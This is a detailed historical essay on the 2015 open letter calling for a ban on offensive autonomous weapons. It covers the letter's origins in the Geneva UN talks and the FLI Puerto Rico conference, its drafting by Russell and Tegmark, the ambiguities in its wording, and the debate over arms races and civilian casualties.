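# The 2015 Open Letter on Autonomous Weapons: Drafting, Text and Release at IJCAI

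## What came before the letter: the UN talks and the Puerto Rico conference

On 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh released a short open letter from researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Its signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, helped write the letter and hosted it online.

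The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This includes armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit preset criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets. A Future of Life Institute podcast credits Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group, with the arms-control phrase "meaningful human control". By 2015, many governments used it for the principle that people must have real control over decisions about targets and attacks. They had not agreed on what this required and were discussing it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

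The letter grew out of a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, active since 2013, and an effort FLI began in January 2015 to organise AI researchers around AI safety in general. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was active in both.

### Russell and the Geneva talks

In a 2022 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell recalled coming to the subject through a February 2013 email from Human Rights Watch, which wanted support for a new campaign against "killer robots". Russell already sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and was familiar with arms control after more than a decade of work on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch warned that a robot might attack children playing with toy guns, and that robots would lack the compassion that can hold a soldier back. Russell was puzzled that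 the organisation was counting on human restraint after four decades of investigating atrocities committed by humans.

Russell has given two accounts of his reply. In the 2022 essay, he made the modest suggestion that computer scientists might begin with a professional code of conduct forbidding them to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. In a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, he remembered writing back that the campaign's reasoning was wrong but that a ban deserved every effort, since small autonomous weapons launched in swarms would amount to weapons of mass destruction. These may have been separate messages, or Russell may have merged some months of thinking in his memory. The accounts agree on the point that matters for the letter, which is that Russell never put much weight on the claim that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants, because an AI researcher would expect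 somebody to solve that problem.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began work in April 2013. It wanted a preemptive ban, one that takes effect before armies field the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2015), which coordinated the coalition. Diplomats then discussed the question at CCW meetings of experts in Geneva. The first, in May 2014, drew 87 states, and the second, on 13–17 April 2015, drew 90, according to the campaign's *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). The meetings were informal. According to the campaign's *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015), states had no mandate to negotiate and would not decide until November 2015 whether to continue the talks, a decision that required consensus.

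Russell spoke on the first afternoon of the April meeting as an invited expert in the session on technical issues. He describes three tasks: clarifying what "autonomy" means, judging whether anyone could build such weapons, and weighing the case for and against them.

The first, defining autonomy, seemed easy. A programmer writes a chess program but does not choose its moves, because within a few moves the program reaches positions nobody has seen before and calculates its next move itself. An autonomous weapon is autonomous in the same sense, because it chooses its target using camera data that the operator does not have at launch. This kind of autonomy does not require consciousness or malice. Wareham reports that Russell called the definition "straight-forward" and no obstacle to an agreement, and said that experts should be able to examine a system's software or hardware and decide whether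 it allows for meaningful human control.

Several delegations found the key terms hard to define. India complained that nobody had a properly understood definition, and France called meaningful human control "too vague". Britain held that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". The British delegates listed ten questions that their targeting staff work through before an attack, and argued that no robotic system foreseeable at the time could answer them. That sets a far higher bar for autonomy than the example of a chess program does. Under Russell's definition, a crude machine that finds and attacks people is already autonomous, however poor its judgment. To some extent, then, Russell and the British were talking about different machines, which partly explains why they disagreed over whether such weapons were near.

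Russell contrasted two forecasts of how soon autonomous weapons would be feasible. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had estimated 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell sided with the roboticists because the components already existed. Quadcopters and other small vehicles could carry a weapon, the vision software in self-driving cars could track people and vehicles, and programs that played multiplayer video games could make tactical decisions. Remotely piloted drones already carried guns and guided missiles. Weapons can also tolerate more errors than self-driving cars. Russell estimated that an 80% success rate would satisfy a military, since it could send three machines instead of one.

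This is a good argument that somebody could soon build a working weapon. It does not show that the weapon would attack only lawful targets, and Russell has since written that AI in 2015 probably could not recognise legitimate targets better than humans do.

That concession matters for the third task because the best argument for autonomous weapons is that their precision would spare civilians. Russell answered that this assumes armies would use them much as they use drones. If more parties used them, more often and against other kinds of target, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improved. Russell had also decided not to rely on moral appeals, because governments distrust one another's morals and the ones that mattered most seemed more likely to respond to self-interest. So he talked about where the technology was heading, towards lethal machines so small and cheap that one side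 could launch a million at once, since none would need a human supervisor.

Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), attended the session and wrote about it in The New Atlantis (2015). Gubrud was a committed supporter of a ban and plainly enjoyed the diplomats' alarm, so the tone should be discounted somewhat, but the account is close to the event. Gubrud reports that Russell complained that delegates dwelt on near-term weapons when they should ask "what is the end point of the arms race". Russell also urged fellow AI researchers to repudiate killer robots in public.

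In the discussion that followed, ICRAC asked where the AI community stood. According to Wareham, Russell replied that the community was in the process of taking a position on the call for a ban and that silence would put its reputation at risk. ICRAC had earlier collected scientists' names in support of a ban, but as of April 2015 AI researchers as a field had not yet made a joint statement on these weapons.

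The talk made Russell "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. Wareham's record of national positions helps to explain the split. Cuba, Pakistan, Ecuador and the Holy See had backed a preemptive ban before Russell spoke, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them at the meeting. Only the United States and Israel said openly that they might acquire fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to do so, but supported neither a ban nor any other new law.

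The appeal to self-interest had failed with the American and British governments, for whom it was chiefly meant. Russell suspected that both wanted to keep military superiority over rivals who would develop AI weapons. That explanation fits the American position better than the British one. Britain said that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that it had no intention of building the weapons.

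Russell writes that, after Geneva, treaty supporters in the AI community realized they would need "more than PowerPoint presentations". He made the case to scientists in a *Nature* comment that May, and the open letter followed in July.

### FLI and the January letter

The second effort had started three months before the Geneva testimony, and weapons were a small part of it. FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, a mix of AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics, according to FLI's review of the year (Conn, *2015*, 2015). The organisers admitted no press, and nobody could pass on a participant's remarks without permission. The programme lists Russell on the organising committee with Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, and the three founders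 of the AI company DeepMind (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015).

Most of the sessions dealt with the economy, the prospects for human-level AI and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Russell spoke on the long-term future of AI. Autonomous weapons came up on the last morning, in a session on law and ethics. The session's description begins with lawsuits over self-driving cars and mentions "military systems" only in its final question. One of the three speakers was Heather Roff of the University of Denver, whom FLI had invited to talk about autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. Roff belonged to ICRAC, one of the campaign's founding members. In April, Roff and Russell both addressed the diplomats in Geneva.

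The conference produced an open letter, referred to here as the January letter. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted over 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. The letter, which FLI published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". It does not mention weapons, but the attached document, which gives examples of such research, does.

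Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) with help from many others, including Roff. The twelve-page paper covers autonomous weapons as the third of five topics under law and ethics, after liability for self-driving vehicles and machine ethics. The entry consists entirely of questions. Can these weapons comply with humanitarian law? If they should be banned, as some organisations had proposed, can anyone define autonomy precisely enough, and can states enforce the ban? If their use is permissible, how should they fit into the chain of command so that someone remains responsible? How should "meaningful human control" be defined? Would the weapons make governments more willing to fight, or start battles by accident?

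*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites the 2012 Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* and ICRAC's call to scientists for the case in favour of a ban, but endorses neither. Its section on computer science mentions weapons twice. They first appear in a list of systems whose development had raised interest in strong guarantees of reliability. Later, under "control", the paper says that for vehicles and weapons platforms it "may be desirable" to keep some form of meaningful human control, and that doing so would take technical work.

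Russell's public position became much firmer in the three months between the entry and the Geneva testimony. In January, Russell and his co-authors asked whether autonomy could be precisely defined and whether a ban could work in practice. In April, he told the CCW that the definition was easy and that inspecting software or hardware should be feasible. No new research supported the change. The agenda may simply have been more cautious than Russell was, because many people had helped to write it.

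The January letter's caution probably helped it spread, because researchers could sign it whether they favoured a ban, opposed one or had no opinion. Conn reports that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the end. Walsh also signed, as did the presidents of IJCAI and of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. FLI gained a long list of signatories and some experience running an open letter, but signing did not imply support for any ban.

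People from both efforts spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Austin, Texas, later that month. Walsh organised a workshop on AI and ethics there on 25 January, and *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Walsh 2015) collects its papers. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded FLI, gave a talk at the workshop, and Russell addressed about 500 people on the long-term future of AI. On 29 January Stephen Goose, director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, debated autonomous weapons with the roboticist Ron Arkin. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (Goose 2015), he told the researchers that fully autonomous weapons would change how wars are fought as well as add a new type of weapon.

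In December, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots credited the talks in Austin, Puerto Rico and at the World Economic Forum in Davos with having "helped pave the way" for the July letter (*2015*, 2015). The campaign had an interest in saying so, and Russell's own essay credits the disappointment in Geneva instead. The campaign's claim is still plausible in a limited form, because by the end of January the leaders of the AI societies had heard the case for a ban directly from its advocates, and Russell, Walsh and Tegmark had all been at the same conference.

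Elon Musk, who attended the Puerto Rico meeting, gave FLI $10 million for research grants. Conn places the announcement at the end of the conference, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots dates it to 15 January. FLI received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. Only one project on the grant list in the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2015) has weapons in its title. This was Roff's "Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control", which received $136,918, or about 2% of the total. Two related grants went to Peter Asaro of The New School, who received $116,974 to study the regulation of autonomous agents, and Wendell Wallach of Yale, who received $180,000 for meetings on the control of autonomous machines. Russell received $342,727 for work on aligning AI systems with human values.

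In January, FLI's researchers listed the definition of meaningful human control as an open question, and on 1 July FLI awarded Roff a grant to study the subject. On 28 July, Russell and Walsh released the letter, which used the phrase without defining it to specify which weapons states should ban.

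## How the text was written and what it demands

The July letter names no author. The Future of Life Institute's website lists two contacts for it, Walsh for journalists and Tegmark for administrative questions. Walsh, Tegmark and Russell have each since given more than one account of their own part in it.

On the day of the release, an NPR report carried by GBH (2015) called the letter Russell's idea and named FLI as its organiser. Tegmark claimed a larger role for himself in the third chapter of his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where he writes that he expressed his worry about an AI arms race in the letter "together with Stuart Russell", with feedback from colleagues at FLI. At the time, Tegmark wrote only that FLI had "helped organize" it, in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), though by October he was calling it "our open letter" in *Wallace defends AI weapons* (2015).

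In Zeta Alpha's 2023 interview, *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, Russell says that he first made the argument in *Nature* "and then that became this open letter". He also uses "we" when describing who put the letter together.

In 2017, VICE's *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating a Terminator* introduced Walsh as the letter's author. Asked why he had wanted to write it, Walsh did not correct the interviewer, but he answered in the plural, about what "my colleagues and I" had seen coming. In August 2015, in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, he claimed only to have "helped publish" and "helped instigate" the letter, and Walsh (2017), in *Beware the Killer Robots*, called himself "one of the organisers". In a 2019 New York Times interview that the NZ Herald republished, he recalled that Tegmark had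 asked for help to "circulate a letter" and that he signed it, which suggests that a text already existed when he joined.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Russell had the idea and had already published much of the wording, he and Tegmark wrote the letter, people at FLI commented on it, and Walsh helped to spread and present it. "Helped organize" is vague enough to fit the account in *Life 3.0*. Only VICE's version does not fit, and Walsh's own statements count against it. None of the accounts shows whether Russell or Tegmark wrote the new passages, such as the comparison with the Kalashnikov rifle.

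### From the *Nature* comment to the letter

The best evidence for Russell's share in writing the letter is that several of its sentences appear almost word for word in his earlier comment, "Take a stand on AI weapons". *Nature* published the comment on 28 May 2015, six weeks after the Geneva testimony, in *Robotics* (2015), a feature in which four researchers discussed the risks of intelligent machines.

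| | *Nature* comment, May 2015 | July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention; "lethal" when the targets include humans | The same, without "lethal" |
| Example | Armed quadcopters that hunt "enemy combatants in a city" | Armed quadcopters that hunt "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria" |
| Timing | "feasible within years, not decades" | The same |
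| Place in history | Third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms | The same |
| Feared endpoint | Millions of small, agile machines that leave people defenceless | Cheap weapons everywhere, including in the hands of terrorists and dictators |
| Law and politics | The laws of war, two US research programmes, the positions of states | None of these |
| Request | Professional societies should take a position | States should ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |

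The letter's new wording of the quadcopter example widens the range of possible targets. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants, so the machine in the *Nature* comment could be acting within the laws of war. "People meeting certain pre-defined criteria" could be anyone, including members of an ethnic group, which the letter mentions as a possible target a few sentences later. The change also fits Russell's view that the debate had focused too much on whether robots can tell soldiers from civilians.

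Taking out "lethal" widened the letter's definition to include weapons that do not target people. The *Nature* comment treats an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles as autonomous but not lethal, because its targets are not people, so Russell's concern does not extend to it. He still drew the line there in 2022, in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The letter's definition covers the missile-defence gun, so Russell and Tegmark needed another word to exclude it and used "offensive".

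They also cut most of the comment's legal and political detail. Russell had written that an attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not do harm out of proportion to its military value, and that AI systems of the time could hardly make such judgments. He had described two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One aimed to fly tiny rotorcraft through buildings at speed, and the other to let teams of aircraft carry out a whole strike when jamming had cut them off from their commander. He had also reported the positions of Germany, Japan, the United States, Britain and Israel.

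In The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, a critic who declined to sign listed six concerns that he said the letter left out, including discrimination, proportionality and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what a robot does. The letter does mention one of the six, that such weapons could make it easier to go to war, but the rest of the list is fair. The cuts suited a petition, because people could sign without having a view on humanitarian law or criticising DARPA by name. Walsh told VICE that the US military has historically been the field's biggest funder, but it is only a guess that this influenced the cuts.

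The request changed most. In *Nature*, Russell wanted the field's professional societies to hold debates, refer the arguments to ethics committees, publish position papers and let their members vote. According to Human Rights Watch, he had told the diplomats in April that several associations were already moving toward votes. The letter bypassed the societies and let each researcher sign on to a position fixed in advance, that there should be a ban. This was probably wise, because in 2023 Russell was still telling Zeta Alpha that the societies would have serious discussions about a policy "fairly soon".

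The letter requires very little of its signatories. Its statement that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons" is much weaker than a promise not to build them, or than the professional code Russell had suggested in 2013.

### The demand, phrase by phrase

The letter makes its only demand in its last sentence, which calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter begins with a broad definition of autonomous weapons, and the last sentence narrows the ban with two conditions, "offensive" and "beyond meaningful human control". Russell later recommended this approach to a committee of the UK Parliament, saying that if states argue over what "autonomous weapon" means, they can write the limits into the ban as separate conditions. However, the letter defines neither condition.

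Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the letter depends on who chooses the target. Russell explained to Zeta Alpha that with a cruise missile, a person supplies the coordinates and needs good reason to believe that the place is a legitimate military target. The type of vehicle is irrelevant, since the letter excludes only missiles and drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". A cruise missile with software that searched an area and picked something to hit would be an autonomous weapon.

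Other weapons are harder to classify. Armies have used self-guiding munitions since the Second World War, as The Cipher Brief pointed out in 2017. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, published the week after the letter, describes a drone that circles over an area and dives into the first radar emitter it detects. The drone picks the particular radar after a person has chosen the area and the kind of target. On a plain reading, it selects its own target and so falls under the definition, but a state that owned one could argue that the target was selected before launch.

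The US Defense Department had dealt with part of this problem in a 2012 directive. Robillard, in *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, quotes its definition of a weapon that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without "further intervention" by an operator. The definition expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override. Russell and Tegmark wrote only "without human intervention", which leaves it unclear whether supervised weapons are included. Omitting "once activated" also invites the literal-minded objection that somebody always switches the machine on. Within days, the philosopher Jai Galliott argued that no robot can kill without human intervention. Replying in The Conversation, Walsh cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone with an automatic mode in which, he wrote, it finds and kills people by itself.

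The word **"offensive"** exempts defensive weapons. "We have nothing against defensive weapons", the authors' colleague Walsh told Galliott, who had brought up the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles. The critic who declined to sign suspected that the exemption was a political calculation, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several Gulf states had spent billions on systems such as Phalanx and the Patriot missile and would never agree to give them up. That is plausible, although he attributed the calculation to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which did not write the letter. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter, it left out "offensive" and described the demand as a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

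The word "offensive" probably cannot settle which weapons the ban would cover. The day after the release, Scharre (2015) remarked in *The Open Letter on the Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* that most countries have ministries of defence, not offence, and asked how anyone would tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Whether a weapon is defensive depends largely on where its owner puts it and for what purpose. Popular Science described a hypothetical swarm of drones built only to destroy other drones. Such a swarm could find enemy drones above a crowd and blow itself up among civilians, even though its purpose sounds as defensive as that of a Phalanx.

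The Korean sentry gun is an even clearer example of the problem. Russell told NPR that it already existed and could kill people by itself at the flip of a switch, and he called the idea of robots tracking and killing humans "repulsive". Walsh also cited it in arguing against Galliott. But a gun that guards a border is defensive in any ordinary sense of the word, so the one deployed weapon that both men gave as an example of the danger seems to fall outside the ban they wanted. If the letter had said "lethal" instead of "offensive", the ban would have covered the sentry gun and still allowed the Phalanx.

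The letter's demand includes the phrase "beyond meaningful human control", but the letter leaves out Russell's earlier warning in *Nature* that states had not yet settled what "meaningful" meant. Heather Roff told Popular Science that people liked the sound of the term and that the question now was "what does it mean?"

The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" can be read in two ways. It may describe all autonomous weapons, since no human chooses their targets, in which case it only adds emphasis. Or it may single out some autonomous weapons, so that a machine would be acceptable if, for example, its commander had confined it to a small area, a short time and one kind of target. A supporter of a total ban could sign the letter with the first reading in mind, and someone who wanted only regulation could sign with the second.

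The second reading can leave the ban covering almost nothing. Roff told the Future of Life Institute about what the British defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the plane has gone off to war on its own initiative. If only such a machine counts as beyond human control, a ban would require no state to give anything up. By 2023 some 70 countries had endorsed a statement against weapons that operate completely outside human control. Russell complained to Zeta Alpha that this seemed to mean weapons that wake up in the morning and decide to start a war, which "no one is even talking about making".

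The letter calls for "a ban" but does not specify which acts it would forbid. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had explicitly called for a ban on development, production and use. Sympathetic readers interpreted the letter differently. Conn, who wrote for FLI, described it as a call for a ban on development, while CSER's *Researchers urge UN to ban autonomous weapons* described a ban on development and use. Walsh wrote in The Conversation on launch day that he expected the technology to exist anyway, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. He hoped a ban would carry enough stigma and consequences to keep regular armies from using it.

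### What the text leaves open

The letter has no addressee, and its text mentions neither the UN nor the CCW. CSER nevertheless called it a letter "to the United Nations", and Walsh wrote that it "urges the United Nations" to support a ban. He also told the New York Times in 2019 that it was addressed to the UN. This was a reasonable inference given the talks in Geneva. NPR went further and reported Russell as saying that a treaty was in the works at the UN, although states had no mandate yet to negotiate one.

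In August 2017, the heads of more than 100 AI and robotics companies signed a letter that was much clearer on this point. According to C4ISRNET's *Experts call for public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2017), the letter addressed the UN's new Group of Governmental Experts and used the diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". But the signatories asked the group only to find a way to protect people from the dangers, and did not call for a ban. The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that they agreed on the risk but not how to address it.

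The letter also omits verification, although Russell knew the subject from the nuclear test ban and had helped to raise the question of enforcement in January. He has since suggested that designers could keep a drone's onboard computer physically separate from its firing circuit, so that only a person could order it to fire, over a remote link. That would make it harder to turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one with a software update. Russell does not think that anyone can stop the software from spreading, but he suggests that manufacturers could check who is buying very large numbers of quadcopters, much as chemical companies must check their customers under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

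Tegmark acknowledged the letter's gaps two years later in *Life 3.0*, which reprints most of the text and then lists questions that a treaty would have to settle. Should the treaty cover only weapons that kill, or also those that blind or seriously injure? Should it ban developing, producing or owning them? If defensive systems remain legal, does a system still count as defensive when its owner can easily move it into enemy territory? And how could anyone enforce the rules when most of the parts have civilian uses, and a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers bombs? Tegmark considers these questions hard for negotiators, but does not see them as a reason to give up on a treaty.

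There is a good case for leaving details such as inspection rules out of the letter. Each added clause could have given someone a reason not to sign. Researchers can agree that an arms race is a bad idea without agreeing on inspection rules, which are for diplomats and lawyers to draft. Popular Science found the 437-word letter "breezy" and closer to a Facebook post than a rallying cry, but thought this hardly mattered beside the number of leading researchers who had endorsed it. Scharre questioned the wording but welcomed the letter as "a valuable step forward" because it brought engineers into the debate.

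This defence works better for the details that Russell and Tegmark left out than for the conditions they included. The weapons that worried them most were small, cheap and aimed at people. At a meeting that Tegmark convened in late 2019, Russell and others considered a ban that would fit this fear more closely by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. Armies could have kept autonomous submarines and tanks, but not swarms of tiny drones. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell judged such a limit better than nothing, but he objected that manufacturers would keep pushing against it and that the world would come to accept machines deciding whom to kill. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have held up partly because they are morally simple. The word "offensive" loses some of that simplicity without singling out the small antipersonnel weapons he feared.

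## The letter's argument: a third revolution in warfare, an arms race and cheap weapons

The letter's case against autonomous weapons takes only a few sentences. As a series of steps, it runs like this:

1. Autonomous weapons are feasible "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. They need no costly or scarce raw materials, so all significant military powers can mass-produce them cheaply, and they become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
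4. Sooner or later they reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom they are ideal tools of assassination, repression and ethnic killing.
5. A military AI arms race would therefore not benefit humanity, and states should prevent it with a ban.

None of this depends on the machines making mistakes. The harm comes from how many people would have them and what those people want.

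### The "third revolution"

Russell and Tegmark begin their argument by writing that people have described autonomous weapons as "the third revolution in warfare", after gunpowder and nuclear arms, but they do not name anyone who has.

The comparison was at least six years old. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, repeated the view that the "robotics revolution" ranks with gunpowder and nuclear bombs, citing Peter Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War*. When Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented the report in Geneva that May, the news site Worldcrunch wrote that "everybody knows" robots will be the next military revolution after those two. Opponents of an early ban used similar language. Arkin (2014), for example, wrote that many people considered robotics a potential new revolution in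 military affairs.

The phrase was common by 2015, though the letter uses it more narrowly. Heyns applied the ranking to robotics in general, then argued that autonomy was a different kind of change. In his account, gunpowder and the nuclear bomb gave soldiers new weapons, whereas an autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's role. Russell and Tegmark kept the ranking but left out this more interesting point.

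The ranking is not evidence for any of the five steps. It also groups gunpowder, which spread around the world, with nuclear weapons, which only nine states have after eighty years, largely because the materials are so hard to get. Russell feared a weapon that would spread like gunpowder and could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb.

### From feasible weapons to a ban

The claim about timing was the easiest to defend. Besides the roboticists' estimate of 18 months, Russell quotes Britain's defence ministry as saying that some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. Yet Britain stated in Geneva that such weapons might never exist. As late as November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that they were 25 or 30 years away.

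Some critics thought the letter too cautious on this point. In *Tech and Science leaders confront strong AI with bold PR*, published on the website Robohub three days after the release, Siegel (2015) argued that the letter undersold the autonomous weapons already in service. This criticism is fair. The US Navy had used the Phalanx gun since 1980 (Chansoria, 2015), but nothing in the letter indicates that any such weapon existed, and it is harder to talk of preventing an arms race "from starting" when some countries already have such weapons. Siegel also argued that the letter exaggerated how close "strong AI" (machines with general, human-like intelligence) was, but the letter never mentions it. Hawking, Musk and Wozniak had each recently warned about AI in general, and their signatures may have made the letter look like another such warning.

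The letter gives no reason why an arms race would be "virtually inevitable", but its supporters offered some. Tegmark later argued that in a dogfight, a drone that reacts instantly should beat one that waits for a pilot on the other side of the world. A country whose rivals have the faster drone will want it too. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an August 2015 essay from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described the general pattern, in which each state improves its own short-term position and all of them end up worse off. Heyns had cited the precedent of aeroplanes and drones, which governments first used only for surveillance and ruled out for attacks until they saw the advantage.

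The letter's claim that an arms race is inevitable once one power moves is plausible, but it is awkward for supporters of a ban because it gives a government that distrusts its rivals a reason to move first. A ban removes that reason only if governments believe the others are complying, so it matters that the letter does not discuss verification.

The point about raw materials is sound, since building a drone does not require enriched uranium. Tegmark expected small autonomous weapons to cost little more than a smartphone once mass-produced. The comparison with the Kalashnikov, the Soviet assault rifle, is more complicated. Those rifles reached guerrillas and warlords mainly because governments made them by the million and then sold them, gave them away or lost control of them. If autonomous weapons spread the same way, a ban on state production would cut off most of the supply.

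In The Conversation, Walsh addressed the objection that terrorists do not care about UN protocols and that cheap weapons are the hardest kind to ban. He granted that a ban would not stop such groups, but argued that they would have to develop the weapons themselves because they could not buy them, and that regular armies could still defend themselves with any defensive technology they liked. He also hoped that stigma would restrain armies.

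The reply is reasonable, though it is hard to reconcile with his remark about how little code it would take to arm a self-driving car. If so little code is enough, a terrorist group does not need an arms dealer, though it probably could not build a very large number of weapons without one. A ban should therefore do more against the swarms that worried Russell than against a single assassination.

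Russell gives another reason why numbers matter. Attacks with autonomous weapons could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any line that the whole world would recognise, whereas a nuclear war has an unmistakable beginning.

Dictators are a separate problem because they run states and do not need a black market to get these weapons. The CCW covers armed conflict, not how a ruler treats people at home. Russell notes that the ban on chemical weapons forbids armies to use irritants that many countries allow their own police to use. An autonomous weapons treaty with the same exception would do nothing about the letter's dictators "wishing to better control their populace".

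In October 2015 Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". Russell, Tegmark and Walsh wrote a joint response, and Tegmark thanked Wallace for airing the arguments publicly. A ban would be unrealistic if the major powers rejected it or nobody could enforce it, and dangerous if some countries complied while their enemies cheated. Walsh's point about defensive technology partly addresses the danger, provided that defences without autonomous counter-attack are good enough, which nobody knew in 2015.

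*Life 3.0* gives the best answer on enforcement. Critics of a ban often suggest making the machines ethical instead, so that they attack only enemy soldiers. Tegmark asks why it would be easier to make an enemy's weapons perfectly ethical than to stop the enemy from producing them. This seems right, because an inspector who finds a prohibited weapon has already found a violation, but would still have to work out how a permitted weapon's software will behave. A ban could still be hard to enforce, even if it is easier to enforce than an ethics requirement.

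### Why the letter passes over civilian deaths

The letter has one sentence on the humanitarian dispute: replacing soldiers with machines may reduce the owner's casualties but may also make going to war easier. It then presents the arms race as "the key question for humanity today" and does not discuss whether machines would kill more or fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Russell preferred this approach, and it makes the argument stronger. The better a weapon is at picking out its victims, the more useful it is to somebody who wants to kill one ethnic group, so better targeting does not weaken the argument. The approach also continues the appeal to self-interest that Russell had made in Geneva. He dismissed the hope that robot armies would fight bloodless wars. He writes that countries could also settle their disputes by playing tiddlywinks, but in practice wars end when one side can no longer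 bear the destruction.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots presented its arguments in a different order. Its essay in Scientific American begins with whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants, whether it can judge proportionate force, and who would be accountable for its killings. It then discusses the arms race, along with hacking and accidental escalation, which the letter leaves out, and finally the moral question of letting machines decide who dies. *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' introduction to a debate among three experts, presented the letter as an echo of the Campaign. But the words it quoted from the Campaign were about protecting civilians and humanitarian law, which Russell and Tegmark had dropped from their argument.

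The letter's opponents mostly continued to discuss civilians. Ron Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist who had debated Goose in Austin, replied in the first week of August with an IEEE Spectrum article, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. Much of it consists of excerpts from a July 2013 paper, two years older than the letter, in which Arkin had already called an outright ban premature. Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) quotes him as "not averse to a ban" but convinced that research should continue for now, because autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians and destroy less property than human soldiers.

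Arkin's main reason is that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when a frightened soldier may shoot at someone he hasn't clearly identified, according to the summary in Reason's *Killer Robots*. The robot would not need a human conscience. It would only have to follow humanitarian law as well as soldiers do, and Arkin leaves open whether robots will be able to. In Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War*, the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman compare such weapons to self-driving cars, arguing that what matters is whether the car reliably causes fewer deaths, even though nobody considers it a moral agent.

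The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan took the same side in the New York Times on 17 August. In *Robot Weapons*, Kaplan (2015) thought that the letter tapped into a growing fear of AI escaping human control, and proposed that sensors and software could make even land mines safer by distinguishing children from adults. Wendell Wallach, who had just received an FLI grant, replied on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank. He objected that most mines are buried, so a camera would show only dirt. More seriously, 161 countries had joined a treaty against anti-personnel mines, and Wallach feared that the promise of smarter mines would weaken it.

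Tegmark accuses defenders of ethical robots of inconsistency. He says they believe the trained soldiers of civilised nations follow the rules of war so badly that robots could do better, yet trust dictators and terrorists to follow those rules when using robots. This is a good reply to anyone who proposes ethical robots as a solution to proliferation, but it is unfair to Arkin, who claims only that a conscientious army could use them to achieve better conduct.

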